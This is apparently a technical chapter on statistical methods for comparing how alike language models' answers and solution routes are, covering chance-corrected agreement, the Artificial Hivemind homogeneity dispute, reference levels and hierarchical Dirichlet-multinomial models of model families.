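Tieman and Markou calculate the expected rate by multiplying two probabilities. The first is the probability that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. If the models err independently at rates e₁ and e₂, this is e₁e₂/(e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂). The second is the probability that two wrong answers from the other 36 models match, which they calculate for each problem from pairs of different samples and then average. In the example, the error rates are 0.8 and 0.4, so the first probability is 0.36. If wrong answers from the other models match half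 the time, the expected rate is 0.18 and the corrected value is (0.27 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18), or about 0.11. The actual calculation pools counts over all problems in a benchmark before dividing.

This baseline accounts for tempting wrong answers but not fully for hard problems, because it uses error rates averaged over the whole benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and two models each err on 10% of samples on the easy ones and 90% on the hard ones. Each model's overall error rate is 50%, so the formula expects both to be wrong in a third of the pairings with at least one error. The true figure is 0.41/0.59, or 69%, even if the samples are independent on every problem. If two wrong answers match half the time, the corrected value would be 0.22 instead of 0. This should affect comparisons between pairs of models less than the overall level of agreement, since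 all the models attempted the same benchmarks.

Tieman and Markou tested whether differences in how models write predict which pairs fail together. They collected fifty responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much two models' responses had in common by compressing them together and separately, and removed the part that the frequencies of individual bytes would predict. Pairs further apart on this measure had less correlated failures. The rank correlation between distance and correlated failure averaged −0.216 over the ten benchmarks (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. It was negative on all ten, but the intervals for individual benchmarks excluded zero on only four.

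The average corrected rate fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs to 0.086 for the most distant. Grouping the pairs by similarity of meaning gave almost equal rates (0.141 and 0.139). The result depends on adjusting for byte frequencies, since the unadjusted compression distance had a weak correlation in the opposite direction. The experiment is also weak evidence about shared routes, because two models can fail together for many reasons other than reasoning in the same way.

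### Applying these measures to routes

Neither measure can be applied to routes without modification. Both distinguish the correct answer from wrong ones, but all sixty solutions to the cube problem are correct. If the analyst entered the solutions' final answers into CAPA, observed and expected agreement would both be 1 and the result would be undefined. Treating one route as "correct" would be arbitrary. CAPA also assumes that models choose uniformly among the wrong options, and a similar assumption would fit routes poorly because some are much more natural than others.

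The method of Tieman and Markou needs less adjustment. The analyst counts all pairings instead of only those with an error, so the observed rate becomes ordinary cross-model agreement. The expected rate on each problem is the average agreement between the remaining models. If those models agree on the cube problem 40% of the time, the corrected value for A and B is (0.35 − 0.40)/0.60, or −0.08. This is weak evidence that A and B differ more than other pairs do, because the observed agreement alone has a standard error of about 0.04. Over many problems, it is best to average the observed and expected agreement separately before dividing, because the corrected value is undefined for any problem on which all the other models use one route.

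The baseline should use only pairs of samples from different models. A model usually agrees with itself more than with others, so including pairs from the same model raises the expected agreement. With 36 other models and five samples from each, only about 2% of all pairs come from the same model, but with three other models and ten samples from each, 31% do. If the baseline uses only pairs from different models and every model has samples on every problem, the differences between observed and expected agreement average exactly zero over all pairs of models, so they can rank the pairs of models but cannot show that models in general agree too much.

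Labelling errors lower the corrected values more than they lower a difference in shares. If a judge mislabels 15% of solutions on two-route problems, each model's distance from an even split shrinks to 0.7 times its true size. Agreement depends on the product of the two models' distances, so its excess over 50% shrinks to 0.7² = 0.49 times its true size. In the example with two problems, agreement falls from 0.82 to 0.66, and the corrected value against the pooled baseline falls from 0.64 to 0.31.

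It also helps to test a baseline on data where the answer is known. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares which sentences models and people select from documents. Two models had a raw overlap of 62.3%, of which the sentences' positions explained 42.0 percentage points. An earlier version of the baseline sometimes drew the same sentence twice, which made the simulated selections too small and the expected overlap too low. The researchers noticed the error because a rule that truncated the text had an excess overlap with random selection well above zero, when it should have had none. After the correction, every comparison with random selection was within 0.006 of zero. For routes, the equivalent check is to simulate models that draw independently from the baseline frequencies and confirm that their average excess agreement is zero.

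## Within-model, cross-prompt and human reference levels for agreement

Kappa and the other baselines based on route frequencies come from models' choices on the problems under study. An analyst can also compare agreement with a level measured elsewhere, such as between two samples from one model, between answers to different prompts, or between people. A dispute in 2025 and 2026 over whether language models give homogeneous answers shows how much the conclusion can depend on which reference level is chosen. The dispute was mostly about embeddings of open-ended text, which separate routes poorly, but the argument about reference levels also applies to routes.

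### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied prompts with no single right answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They took 100 prompts from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 responses to each from every model, reporting 25 models in detail. They measured similarity by the cosine between the responses' embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Responses from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Responses from the same model averaged more than 0.8 in 79% of cases. As a baseline, they paired responses at random from the whole collection, and these pairs all scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

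Some of the evidence is shared wording, which can be seen without embeddings. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different developers, both used phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a phone case. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word, although this is less surprising because they share a developer.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that almost any writer's answers to the same prompt would be more similar to each other than the random pairs are. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, vocabulary and format even if their ideas are completely different. A random pair, such as a blurb for an invented religion and an answer about doubling the oxygen in the air, shares none of these. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the measurement, the median similarity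 of random pairs was about 0.11.

They therefore measured how similar responses to the same prompt are when they express different ideas, using responses from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared. For 50 prompts, they clustered the responses by their embeddings and treated each cluster as a different idea. Responses from different clusters had a median similarity of 0.723. This method is partly circular, because the same embeddings define the clusters and measure the similarity. For 15 of the prompts, they also had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read 100 responses per prompt and assign each one to a core idea. Responses assigned to different ideas had a median similarity of 0.703.

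Suppose that pairs of responses with the same idea score 0.85 on average, pairs with different ideas score 0.70, and all pairs of responses to a prompt average 0.75. That average is a third of the way from 0.70 to 0.85, so one pair in three shares an idea. But measured from the cross-prompt level of 0.11, 0.75 is 86% of the way to 0.85, which looks like near-total agreement.

The stricter comparison does not remove the whole effect. Jiang and colleagues found that 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with min-p sampling, which is meant to make responses more varied. Among pairs with different ideas, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 32% scored above 0.8 when they used the clusters to tell ideas apart, and 20% when they used the language model's labels. They conclude that a two- to threefold effect remains. But the 61.2% comes from pairs of responses by the same model, while the different-idea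 pairs come from responses pooled across models. This remaining effect is therefore better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they agree with one another.

Another of the original measurements has the same problem. For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar responses from all 25 models and found that they came from about eight models on average. If each model answered in its own way, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 responses drawn at random would come from about 21.9 models. Eight is about a third of the way from 1 to 21.9, but neither endpoint is an estimate of the result for 25 independent writers answering the same prompt.

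Labelling the content gives a more direct answer. Jiang and colleagues described the metaphors about time as two clusters, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weaving. When Claude Fable 5 labelled what each of 2,150 responses compared time to, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. Two responses drawn at random would both mention a river about 81% of the time. The description of two clusters was wrong, but the responses do concentrate on one metaphor, and Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute this.

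They do dispute that time is a typical topic. In their own sample from 15 newer models, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the labelled metaphors about time but only 23% of those about nature. Average embedding similarity, pooled over models, was about 0.70 for time and 0.60 for nature, so a large difference in content produced a fairly small difference in similarity.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings may not capture the full range of creative variation, and that an analysis finding patterns such as the split between rivers and weaving may oversimplify creative expression.

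### Normalised similarity

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, use a model's similarity to itself as the upper reference. They took at least thirty responses from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended prompts and compared them with 25 measures. For each measure, they calculated the average distance between responses to the same prompt from one model (D within) and from two models (D between), and the average distance between random pairs from all prompts and models (D random). Their normalised similarity is

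N = (D random − D between) / (D random − D within).

It is 1 if two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and 0 if they differ as much as random pairs. The table shows five of the measures. BLEU and ROUGE-L measure shared wording, and sentence matching uses embeddings of individual sentences instead of whole responses.

| Measure | Within a model | Between models | Random pairs | N |
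|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of whole response | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| BLEU | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Opening phrase | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. The figures support this, but the contrast between 0.905 and 0.341 probably overstates it. The random pairs mostly answer different prompts, so the lower reference is the one that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. A shared topic brings embeddings much closer together even when the ideas differ, but it probably adds little to the overlap in exact wording. Replacing the random-pair distance of 0.895 with 0.30, roughly the distance between different ideas in the earlier study, would lower N for embeddings from 0.905 to about 0.62. This is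 only an illustration, because the two studies used different embedding models and prompts.

Qiu and colleagues recognise part of the difficulty. They treat N as a relative ranking of measures and report the raw distances beside it. They study change over time using only raw distances, because N can fall either when models move apart or when each model becomes more repetitive.

Between 2024 and 2026, distances within models in the five families studied changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17 of them. Distances between models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14. The direction of the trend in content depended on the measure, as the distance between models fell by 10.0% with whole-response embeddings but rose by 9.6% with sentence matching. Human ratings somewhat favour the sentence-matching result. On 90 pairs of responses, people's ratings of similarity in meaning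 had a correlation of 0.606 with sentence matching and 0.417 with whole-response embeddings.

### Upper and lower references for routes

The same calculation works for routes, with agreement in place of distance:

(cross-model agreement − lower reference) / (mean self-agreement − lower reference).

On the cube problem, the cross-model agreement is 0.35 and the mean self-agreement is 0.40. If the lower reference is the one-third agreement expected from uniform choice among three routes, the result is

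(0.350 − 0.333) / (0.400 − 0.333) = 0.25.

Mean self-agreement is an upper reference because true cross-model agreement cannot exceed it. The gap between them is half the squared distance between the two route distributions, so it is zero only if the distributions are identical. For A and B, the gap is 0.05, half the corrected squared distance of 0.10.

One model's self-agreement is not enough as a reference level. In the earlier example, the two models use the bijection 95% and 75% of the time. They agree with each other 72.5% of the time, but the second agrees with itself only 62.5% of the time.

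The Morisita–Horn overlap of 0.875 comes from the same formula with a lower reference of zero, since 0.35/0.40 = 0.875. Zero is the cross-prompt level when route labels are specific to each problem, because a solution to the cube problem and a solution to a geometry problem cannot share a route. It is also the level for different ideas, because two solutions by different routes do not match, however similar their wording. Labelling routes therefore removes the effect of shared topic, which inflated the embedding scores, but it does not measure how often two models with unrelated preferences would use the same route by chance.

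Suppose we keep model B's shares of 30%, 50% and 20% but assign them to the three routes in a random order. B's agreement with A would then average exactly one third, the level expected from uniform chance, and the overlap would average 0.333/0.40, or about 0.83. An overlap of 0.875 is only slightly higher. The two distributions have a lot in common, as most fairly even distributions over three routes do, but the models' preferences hardly coincide.

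The small excess over one third equals the sum, over the routes, of (A's share − 1/3) × (B's share − 1/3). The bijection contributes −0.009, casework −0.006 and inclusion–exclusion +0.031, for a total of about 0.017. The models use different routes most often, and they agree slightly more than chance only because both tend not to use inclusion–exclusion.

The result depends heavily on the lower reference, as the table shows.

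| Lower reference | Agreement at that level | Position of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| No shared routes | 0 | 0.875 |
| Uniform choice among four routes, including recursion | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Uniform choice among three routes | 0.333 | 0.25 |

Adding recursion to the list of routes moves the models from a quarter to two-thirds of the way between the two references. The analyst therefore has to fix the list before looking at the counts and report the three levels of agreement as well as the ratio. The ratio is also imprecise here because the two references are only 0.067 apart, while the observed cross-model agreement has a standard error of about 0.04.

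The warning about trends also applies here. If later versions of A and B still agreed 35% of the time but their mean self-agreement rose to 0.50, their position would fall from 0.25 to 0.10, even though the models would be no less likely to give two users the same route.

### Human solvers as a reference

Uniform chance is easy to calculate but unrealistic, because some routes are much easier to find than others. A sample of people who solved the problem separately would show how often the problem itself leads different solvers to the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues identify the lack of such a human comparison as the main gap in the evidence about homogeneity. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so models' preference for that metaphor could be a collapse in variety or a reflection of human writing. People also give identical answers when a prompt strongly suggests one,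 as in completing the phrase "as busy as a".

For the cube problem, the human reference is the probability that two different people use the same route. Suppose thirty people solve it, 21 by bijection, 6 by casework and 3 by inclusion–exclusion. Of the 435 pairs of people, 210 + 15 + 3 = 228 share a route, or 52%. Models A and B agree 35% of the time, which would be less often than two people but slightly more often than uniform chance. If the people had instead split 12, 10 and 8, two people would agree 32% of the time, slightly less often than the models.

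Thirty people are too few to establish whether people and models differ in agreement on a single problem. With the first set of counts, human agreement has a standard error of about 0.09, so the difference of 0.17 between people and models is less than two standard errors. The comparison becomes useful when averaged over many problems. People and models should get the same wording of each problem, and the judge should label their solutions together, without knowing which are human.

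The analyst also has to choose which measure of model agreement to compare with agreement between people. Cross-model agreement fits the question of whether two models are more alike than two people. If the concern is that many users will get the same ideas from one model, the comparison should use that model's self-agreement, which is 0.44 for A. If half of the users asked A and half asked B, two users chosen at random would get the same route about 37.5% of the time. Agreement between the answers users receive is more relevant to Jiang and colleagues' argument, because they worry about the effect of repeated exposure to similar outputs.

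Independent human solutions are hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot on three prompts with paid online participants, but did not use it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Supervised sessions would avoid this for mathematics problems. The students in Asano and colleagues' data worked in person, but some worked in pairs, and each pair provides only one independent choice of route.

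Published solutions are a poor substitute for solutions from people who worked alone. Like a model's list of strategies, a website's list does not show how often people use each route, and someone who has read the first solution has little reason to post it again. Posted solutions will therefore tend to agree less than independent ones, which would make models look too homogeneous. Participants who have already seen a published solution may all repeat it, which would inflate human agreement and make models look too diverse. The analyst can ask participants whether they recognise the problem, or can use new problems, which also reduces the chance that the models learned the solution in training.

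People who have never met may still share a textbook or a style of teaching. If schools teach students to count arrangements by looking for a bijection, human agreement will be high for a reason that has little to do with the problem. If models agree no more than these students do, much of their agreement could still come from common training data. The human reference can show whether models are more alike than people with a particular education, but not how often solvers with nothing in common would agree.

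If strong solvers see the bijection more often than beginners do, accurate models may also agree more than a mixed group of students simply because they are better at mathematics. People of similar accuracy would be a fairer comparison. Recruiting from several countries would help the analyst estimate the effect of schooling by comparing agreement between people from the same school system with agreement between people from different ones. If people from the same system agreed much more, that would suggest that teaching accounts for much of the human agreement, and pairs from different systems would be the better reference for the models.

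## Comparing model families with hierarchical models

To test whether models from different families differ more than models within one family, we need several models from each family. Suppose A, D and E belong to one family, and B, C and F belong to another. Each model solves the cube problem thirty times.

| Family | Model | Bijection | Casework | Inclusion–exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's family | A | 18 | 9 | 3 |
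| A's family | D | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| A's family | E | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| B's family | B | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| B's family | C | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| B's family | F | 9 | 18 | 3 |

The totals are 51, 27 and 12 for A's family and 30, 45 and 15 for B's. Pearson's test on these totals gives a statistic of 10.3 and a p-value of 0.006. This is good evidence of a difference among these six models, but much weaker evidence of a difference between the families.

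### Models as the units

A claim about families extends to models that the analyst did not sample, so it depends on how much models within a family vary. Sampling thirty more solutions from model A does not measure that variation.

Suppose two families are alike: in both, models use the bijection in half of their samples on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between models. An analyst takes three models from each family and tests whether the family totals for bijections and all other solutions differ. At the 5% level, the test falsely rejects equality 18% of the time with 30 samples per model and 76% of the time with 1,000. The error rate rises with more samples per model because the test gets better at detecting chance differences between the chosen models.

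A permutation test avoids this error by shuffling whole models between families. There are 20 ways to choose three of six models for A's family, but swapping the names of the two families leaves every distance unchanged, so only 10 groupings are distinct. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/10, even when the real grouping separates the models best. With four models in each family, there are 35 groupings and the minimum is 0.029. With three families of three models, there are 280 groupings and the minimum is 0.004.

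Adding samples and problems does not change these limits, but it makes the distances between models more precise, so the true grouping is more likely to rank first if the families really differ.

### Distance-based analysis of variance

The usual statistic for such a test comes from PERMANOVA, or permutational multivariate analysis of variance. Ordinary analysis of variance compares the spread of group averages with the spread within groups. PERMANOVA makes the same comparison using only the distances between pairs of members. This works because the sum of squared deviations from an average equals the sum of squared distances over all pairs, divided by the number of members.

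For the six models, the squared distances between route shares add up to 1.26 over all 15 pairs, so the total sum of squares is 1.26/6 = 0.21. The three pairs within each family add up to 0.10, which gives 0.10/3 + 0.10/3 = 0.067 within families. The remaining 0.143 lies between families. Dividing each part by its degrees of freedom gives

F = (0.143/1) / (0.067/4) = 8.6.

The next largest value among the ten groupings is 3.9, so the true grouping has the largest value and the p-value is 0.10. With many problems, the analyst adds the sums of squares across problems and applies each regrouping of the models to every problem.

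Sampling noise inflates these distances, as it did for A and B. Subtracting its expected contribution of 0.04 leaves an average of −0.007 within families and 0.078 between them, so the models within each family show no detectable difference. When models have unequal sample sizes, the analyst should use the corrected distances. F is unstable with corrected distances because its denominator can be zero or negative, so the difference between the two averages is a better statistic.

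La Rosa, Brooks and colleagues (2012), in *Hypothesis Testing and Power Calculations for Taxonomic-Based Human Microbiome Data*, criticise permutation tests of this kind because the tests assume that members vary equally within every group. False rejections can become more common when members don't. If one family contains three sizes of one model and another contains a mathematics specialist, a coding specialist and a general model, a small p-value might reflect the difference in spread. La Rosa and colleagues also object that such tests do not show how the compositions differ. Reporting each family's average route shares next to F addresses this second objection but not the first.

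### Pairs that share a model

The fifteen distances are not independent, because each model appears in five pairs. Replacing model E, for example, would change a third of the data. A t-test that compares the six distances within families with the nine between families, allowing for unequal variances, gives a p-value of about 0.01, but it treats the distances as fifteen independent observations.

The nine distances between families also provide only one comparison of the family averages. Their mean, 0.118, equals the squared distance between the two averages (0.096) plus the scatter of the models around each average (0.011 for each family). If the analyst happened to choose three unusual models from one family, all nine distances would tend to rise together.

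Treating pairs of models as independent can make standard errors much too small. Suppose the agreement between two models is the sum of a contribution from each, as it might be if some models follow popular routes more closely than others. With n models, the variance of the average agreement over all pairs is then n − 1 times what the analyst would calculate by assuming independence. When the analyst compares pairs within families to pairs between families, the models' contributions cancel if all families are the same size, but generally not otherwise.

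The remedy is to resample models and recalculate every distance among those drawn, as Tieman and Markou did with their 38 models. The analyst should leave out distances between copies of the same model, which are always zero. Resampling needs far more than three models per family, because when three are drawn from three with replacement, one draw in nine contains the same model three times and leaves no distance within that family.

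### From multinomial counts to a Dirichlet distribution

A hierarchical model represents the variation between AI models directly, instead of avoiding it by shuffling. It starts from the multinomial distribution, which describes n independent samples with fixed route probabilities. If all models had the same probabilities p, a model's counts x₁, x₂, … would have probability

n!/(x₁! x₂! …) × p₁^x₁ p₂^x₂ … .

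The next step gives each model its own route probabilities, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with mean π, the problem's route profile, which is the average route distribution across models. The total concentration κ determines how closely models follow the profile. When κ is large, nearly all models have route probabilities close to π. When κ is close to zero, each model uses one route almost exclusively, and π gives the proportion of models that favour each route.

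Averaging the multinomial probability over all the values that p might take gives the Dirichlet-multinomial likelihood,

n!/(x₁! x₂! …) × Γ(κ)/Γ(n + κ) × the product over routes of Γ(x + κπ)/Γ(κπ),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole.

The Dirichlet distribution gives a route's probability a variance of π(1 − π)/(1 + κ) across models. The intraclass correlation is this variance divided by its maximum, π(1 − π), so

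ρ = 1/(1 + κ).

Here each cluster is one model's samples on one problem, and ρ measures how much more often two samples agree if they come from the same model. Two samples from different models agree with probability Σπ², and two from the same model agree with probability Σπ² + ρ(1 − Σπ²). For the cube problem, average self-agreement over the six models is 0.400 and average cross-model agreement is 0.378. This gives ρ = 0.022/0.622, or about 0.035, and a concentration of about 27.

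Other researchers had already fitted the Dirichlet-multinomial distribution to microbiome data, and La Rosa and colleagues used it to test for differences between groups. The people in their study correspond to AI models, bacterial groups to routes, and DNA sequences to sampled solutions. They studied 24 people, with samples from their saliva and from above and below the gum line. In their illustration, a multinomial model implies that everyone's bacterial shares converge to the same values as the number of sequences grows, whereas under a Dirichlet-multinomial model, differences between people remain however many sequences there are. If a test doesn't account for these differences, they are counted as differences between groups.

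Their test for two groups works much like a t-test, comparing average shares while allowing the variation between members to differ by group. For the cube problem, it would roughly match Pearson's test on the family totals, because the estimated variation within each family is no greater than sampling noise. But three models per family give a poor estimate of that variation. If the true intraclass correlation within families were 0.03, models would appear at least this similar about 11% of the time. The design effect would then be 1 + 29 × 0.03 = 1.87, which would reduce the statistic from 10.3 to 5.5 and raise the p-value from 0.006 to 0.06.

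### Adding levels for models and families

A Dirichlet distribution can also describe how families vary around the problem's profile. For model m from family f on problem i, the full structure is:

- the counts are multinomial with probabilities p(m, i);
- p(m, i) follows a Dirichlet distribution around the family's profile φ(f, i), with concentration κ_M;
- φ(f, i) follows a Dirichlet distribution around the problem's profile π(i), with concentration κ_F.

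Each problem has its own profile, so route labels can be specific to the problem. Only the two concentrations are common to all problems. The likelihood for one problem is the product of its models' Dirichlet-multinomial probabilities, averaged over the possible family profiles. That average has no simple formula, so software approximates it by simulation.

Let ρ_F = 1/(1 + κ_F) and ρ_M = 1/(1 + κ_M), where κ_F and κ_M are the concentrations. Differences between families account for a share ρ_F of the variation among all samples on a problem, and differences between models of the same family account for a share (1 − ρ_F)ρ_M. The rest comes from randomness in each model's own sampling.

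Agreement rates give rough estimates of ρ_F and ρ_M. On the cube problem, two samples agree 40.0% of the time if they come from the same model, 40.3% if they come from different models in one family, and 36.1% if they come from different families. The estimate of ρ_F is therefore (0.403 − 0.361)/(1 − 0.361) = 0.066. The estimate of ρ_M is slightly below zero, so the analyst would report zero.

If the labels mean the same thing for every problem, another Dirichlet level can describe how problem profiles vary around an overall average, with intraclass correlation ρ_P. The table shows the division for ρ_P = 0.50, ρ_F = 0.05 and ρ_M = 0.10.

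| Source of variation | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Between problems | ρ_P | 50% |
| Between families | (1 − ρ_P)ρ_F | 2.5% |
| Between models in a family | (1 − ρ_P)(1 − ρ_F)ρ_M | 4.75% |
| Between samples from one model | the remainder | 42.75% |

The most useful single figure for the family claim is the proportion of the variation between models that follows family lines. It equals the family share divided by the sum of the family and model shares, here 2.5/7.25, or 34%. If labels are specific to each problem, the analyst can still report this figure but not the variation between problems, which would depend on arbitrary names.

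The main result of *DEPART* (2026) is likewise a division of variance, in this case for the accuracy of language models across languages. Its data are crossed, because every model is tested on every benchmark in every language. Route data are partly crossed and partly nested, because every model attempts every problem but each model belongs to one family.

This model has a serious weakness when there are few families. It treats the family profiles on each problem as new draws, so a hundred problems count as a hundred replications even with only two families. But A and D might be close on all hundred problems for a reason unrelated to family, such as similar size. The model would then give a precise estimate of a family effect that would not recur with other members of the same families. One check is to refit the hierarchical model for each of the ten groupings of the six AI models. If several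 false groupings also produce clear "family" effects, the reported interval is much too narrow to support a claim about families.

### Regression for labels shared across problems

Multinomial logistic regression is an alternative if the categories mean the same thing on every problem. It models the logarithm of the ratio between two routes' probabilities, for example

ln(bijection/casework) = overall average + problem effect + family effect + model effect.

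Each route except casework, the reference, has its own equation of this form. The problem, family and model effects are random effects, which means the regression treats them as draws from distributions and estimates how widely they vary. Further terms can let a family's preference vary from problem to problem.

In the cube totals, the log ratio of bijections to casework is ln(51/27) = 0.64 for A's family and ln(30/45) = −0.41 for B's. The difference is 1.04, so the ratio is 2.8 times as high in A's family. A family effect in this regression is a preference for a category across all problems, so the labels have to match from one problem to the next.

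Where labels do match, regression is more flexible than the Dirichlet hierarchy. Each route can have its own variance, which suits a route that some models use constantly and others never use. Two routes can also become more common together, whereas under a Dirichlet distribution, when one route becomes more common, each of the others becomes less common on average. The analyst can include settings such as temperature and reasoning effort as predictors.

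*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) applies this kind of adjustment to success rates. Its best-fitting statistical model was a hierarchical beta-binomial, the two-outcome version of the Dirichlet-multinomial. It included token counts, tool access, prompts and temperature, and let the effect of temperature vary by AI model. Adding another level for broad domains made the fit slightly worse, so adding levels does not always improve the fit.

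### Partial pooling, priors and checks

A hierarchical model improves estimates for individual models by drawing on the others. With n samples and a known profile and concentration, the best estimate of a model's share for a route is

(x + κπ)/(n + κ).

On the cube problem, the profile gives the bijection 45%. Model A used the bijection in 18 of 30 samples, so with κ = 27 its estimate falls from 0.60 to (18 + 12.15)/57 = 0.53, while model B's rises from 0.30 to 0.37. This adjustment is called partial pooling. If A had used the bijection in 600 of 1,000 samples, its estimate would stay at 0.60. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) also puts a Dirichlet prior on the outcomes of each problem, but doesn't learn the prior's concentration from other models. If that prior counts as one extra sample for each route, A's estimate is (18 + 1)/(30 + 3) = 0.58.

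Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute present a general framework and software for such analyses in *HiBayES*. They argue that "flat" analyses, which share no information between groups, overstate effects, and that partial pooling gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. They name differences between model families as a possible level of the hierarchy, but their worked equations concern right and wrong answers rather than solution routes.

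*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with simpler intervals and with resampling whole clusters. Methods that ignored the hierarchy gave biased estimates that could suggest false differences between models. On a benchmark of multi-step tasks, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from cluster resampling. The researchers built their models into the HiBayES package, so the comparison is not an independent evaluation of that package. Stable estimates can also be inaccurate, because a strong assumption can keep them at the wrong value.

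Bayesian models such as these require priors, which describe how plausible each parameter value is before we see the data. Priors matter most when the data contain little information, and a handful of families reveal very little about how much families vary. Even if we could observe the family effects exactly and they were normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation would run from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate with two families, from 0.60 to 2.9 times with five, and from 0.69 to 1.8 times with ten.

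A prior that looks neutral can therefore determine the result. A uniform prior on ρ_F between 0 and 1 puts half of its probability on concentrations below 1. At a concentration of 1, with two routes that are equally popular overall, 41% of families would use one of the routes more than 90% of the time. Few analysts would expect this for the cube problem. It is better to simulate route shares from several priors, discard the priors that produce implausible shares, and report how the family share changes under the rest. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further by specifying ranges, instead of single values, for the numbers that define its priors. Its model is a two-outcome hierarchy with a mean and a concentration for each domain.

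After fitting the model, the analyst should simulate new data from it and compare them with the real counts. Useful quantities to compare are the number of problems on which a model uses only one route, the number of routes that appear in only one family, and the variation between models, measured separately for common and rare routes. If the simulated models vary too little on common routes and too much on rare ones, a single concentration parameter is not adequate. La Rosa and colleagues similarly note that a significant result from their test for excess variation shows that the Dirichlet-multinomial fits better than the multinomial, but the Dirichlet-multinomial might still fit badly.

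### Testing the averages of the sampled models

*Testing High-dimensional Multinomials with Applications to Text Analysis* (Cai, Ke and Turner, 2023) presents a test of whether groups have equal average distributions when members of a group may differ. Its motivating example compares groups of online reviewers, where each review has its own word frequencies. The test can be applied to model families by treating each model as a review and each route as a word. A likelihood-ratio test would be unsuitable because it assumes that all members of a group share one distribution.

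The DELVE statistic starts with the squared distances between the observed group averages and the overall average, weighted by sample size. It subtracts an unbiased estimate of the contribution from sampling noise, as in the correction for two models, then divides by an estimated standard error. If the group averages are equal, the result approximately follows a standard normal distribution, regardless of differences within groups.

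The null hypothesis is that the sampled models A, D and E together have the same average route shares as B, C and F together, with each model weighted by its sample count. Because the test treats these six models as fixed, it can give a p-value below 0.10 with only three models per family, but a rejection does not extend to other models in the families.

The theory also requires many categories, as in a vocabulary, but a single problem has few routes. For the cube problem, the corrected statistic is more than four times its estimated standard error, which gives a nominal p-value below 0.0001. If all six models shared the overall profile, the true probability of a value this large would be about 0.002. With three routes, the statistic depends on only two independent squared quantities, so large values are more common than under a normal distribution. Summing the corrected distances and their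 variances over many problems would make the normal approximation more reasonable.

### Evidence on model families

The evidence on model families is more about answers and reasoning style than solution routes. Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family wrote more similar text than models of similar size did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. It used 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice problems from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 problems from Stanford's HELM leaderboard.

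On the Hugging Face data, two otherwise average models with different developers and architectures chose the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 13% for random choices among the wrong options. A shared developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement and a shared architecture with 7.6 points more. On HELM, a shared developer was associated with only 2.2 points more. In a third data set, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the association with a shared developer was not statistically significant.

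On HELM, predicted agreement rose by 13.6 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, about six times the rise for a shared developer. On the Hugging Face data, the same difference in accuracy went with a rise of 5 points. An analysis of families therefore needs to account for accuracy, because two families of strong models may look alike only because both are accurate.

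Each observation in the regressions is a pair of models, with 60,726 pairs in the Hugging Face data, and Kim and colleagues describe no correction for pairs that share a model. The reported standard errors are therefore probably too small. The developer effect on HELM would lose significance if its true standard error were two and a half times the reported one. The association on the Hugging Face data is more secure, because it would lose significance only if the true standard error were more than ten times the reported one.

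Agreement on the Hugging Face data was also lower for models of very different sizes. Families often contain a small, a medium and a large model, which increases the distances within them. An analyst could restrict the shuffling of family labels to models of similar size, but this would considerably reduce the test's power. Two families with one model at each of three sizes allow four distinct groupings, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.25, and getting below 0.05 would require at least six sizes.

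In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to propose contrasts between reasoning strategies, such as top-down and bottom-up, and grouped 4,057 of these into six. They then classified each solution on all six. They compared three sizes of DeepSeek's Distill-R1 (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) on three benchmarks, and the shares of solutions using each strategy were very similar across sizes. Most differences had a Cohen's d below 0.1, which corresponds to about 5 percentage points for shares near a half.

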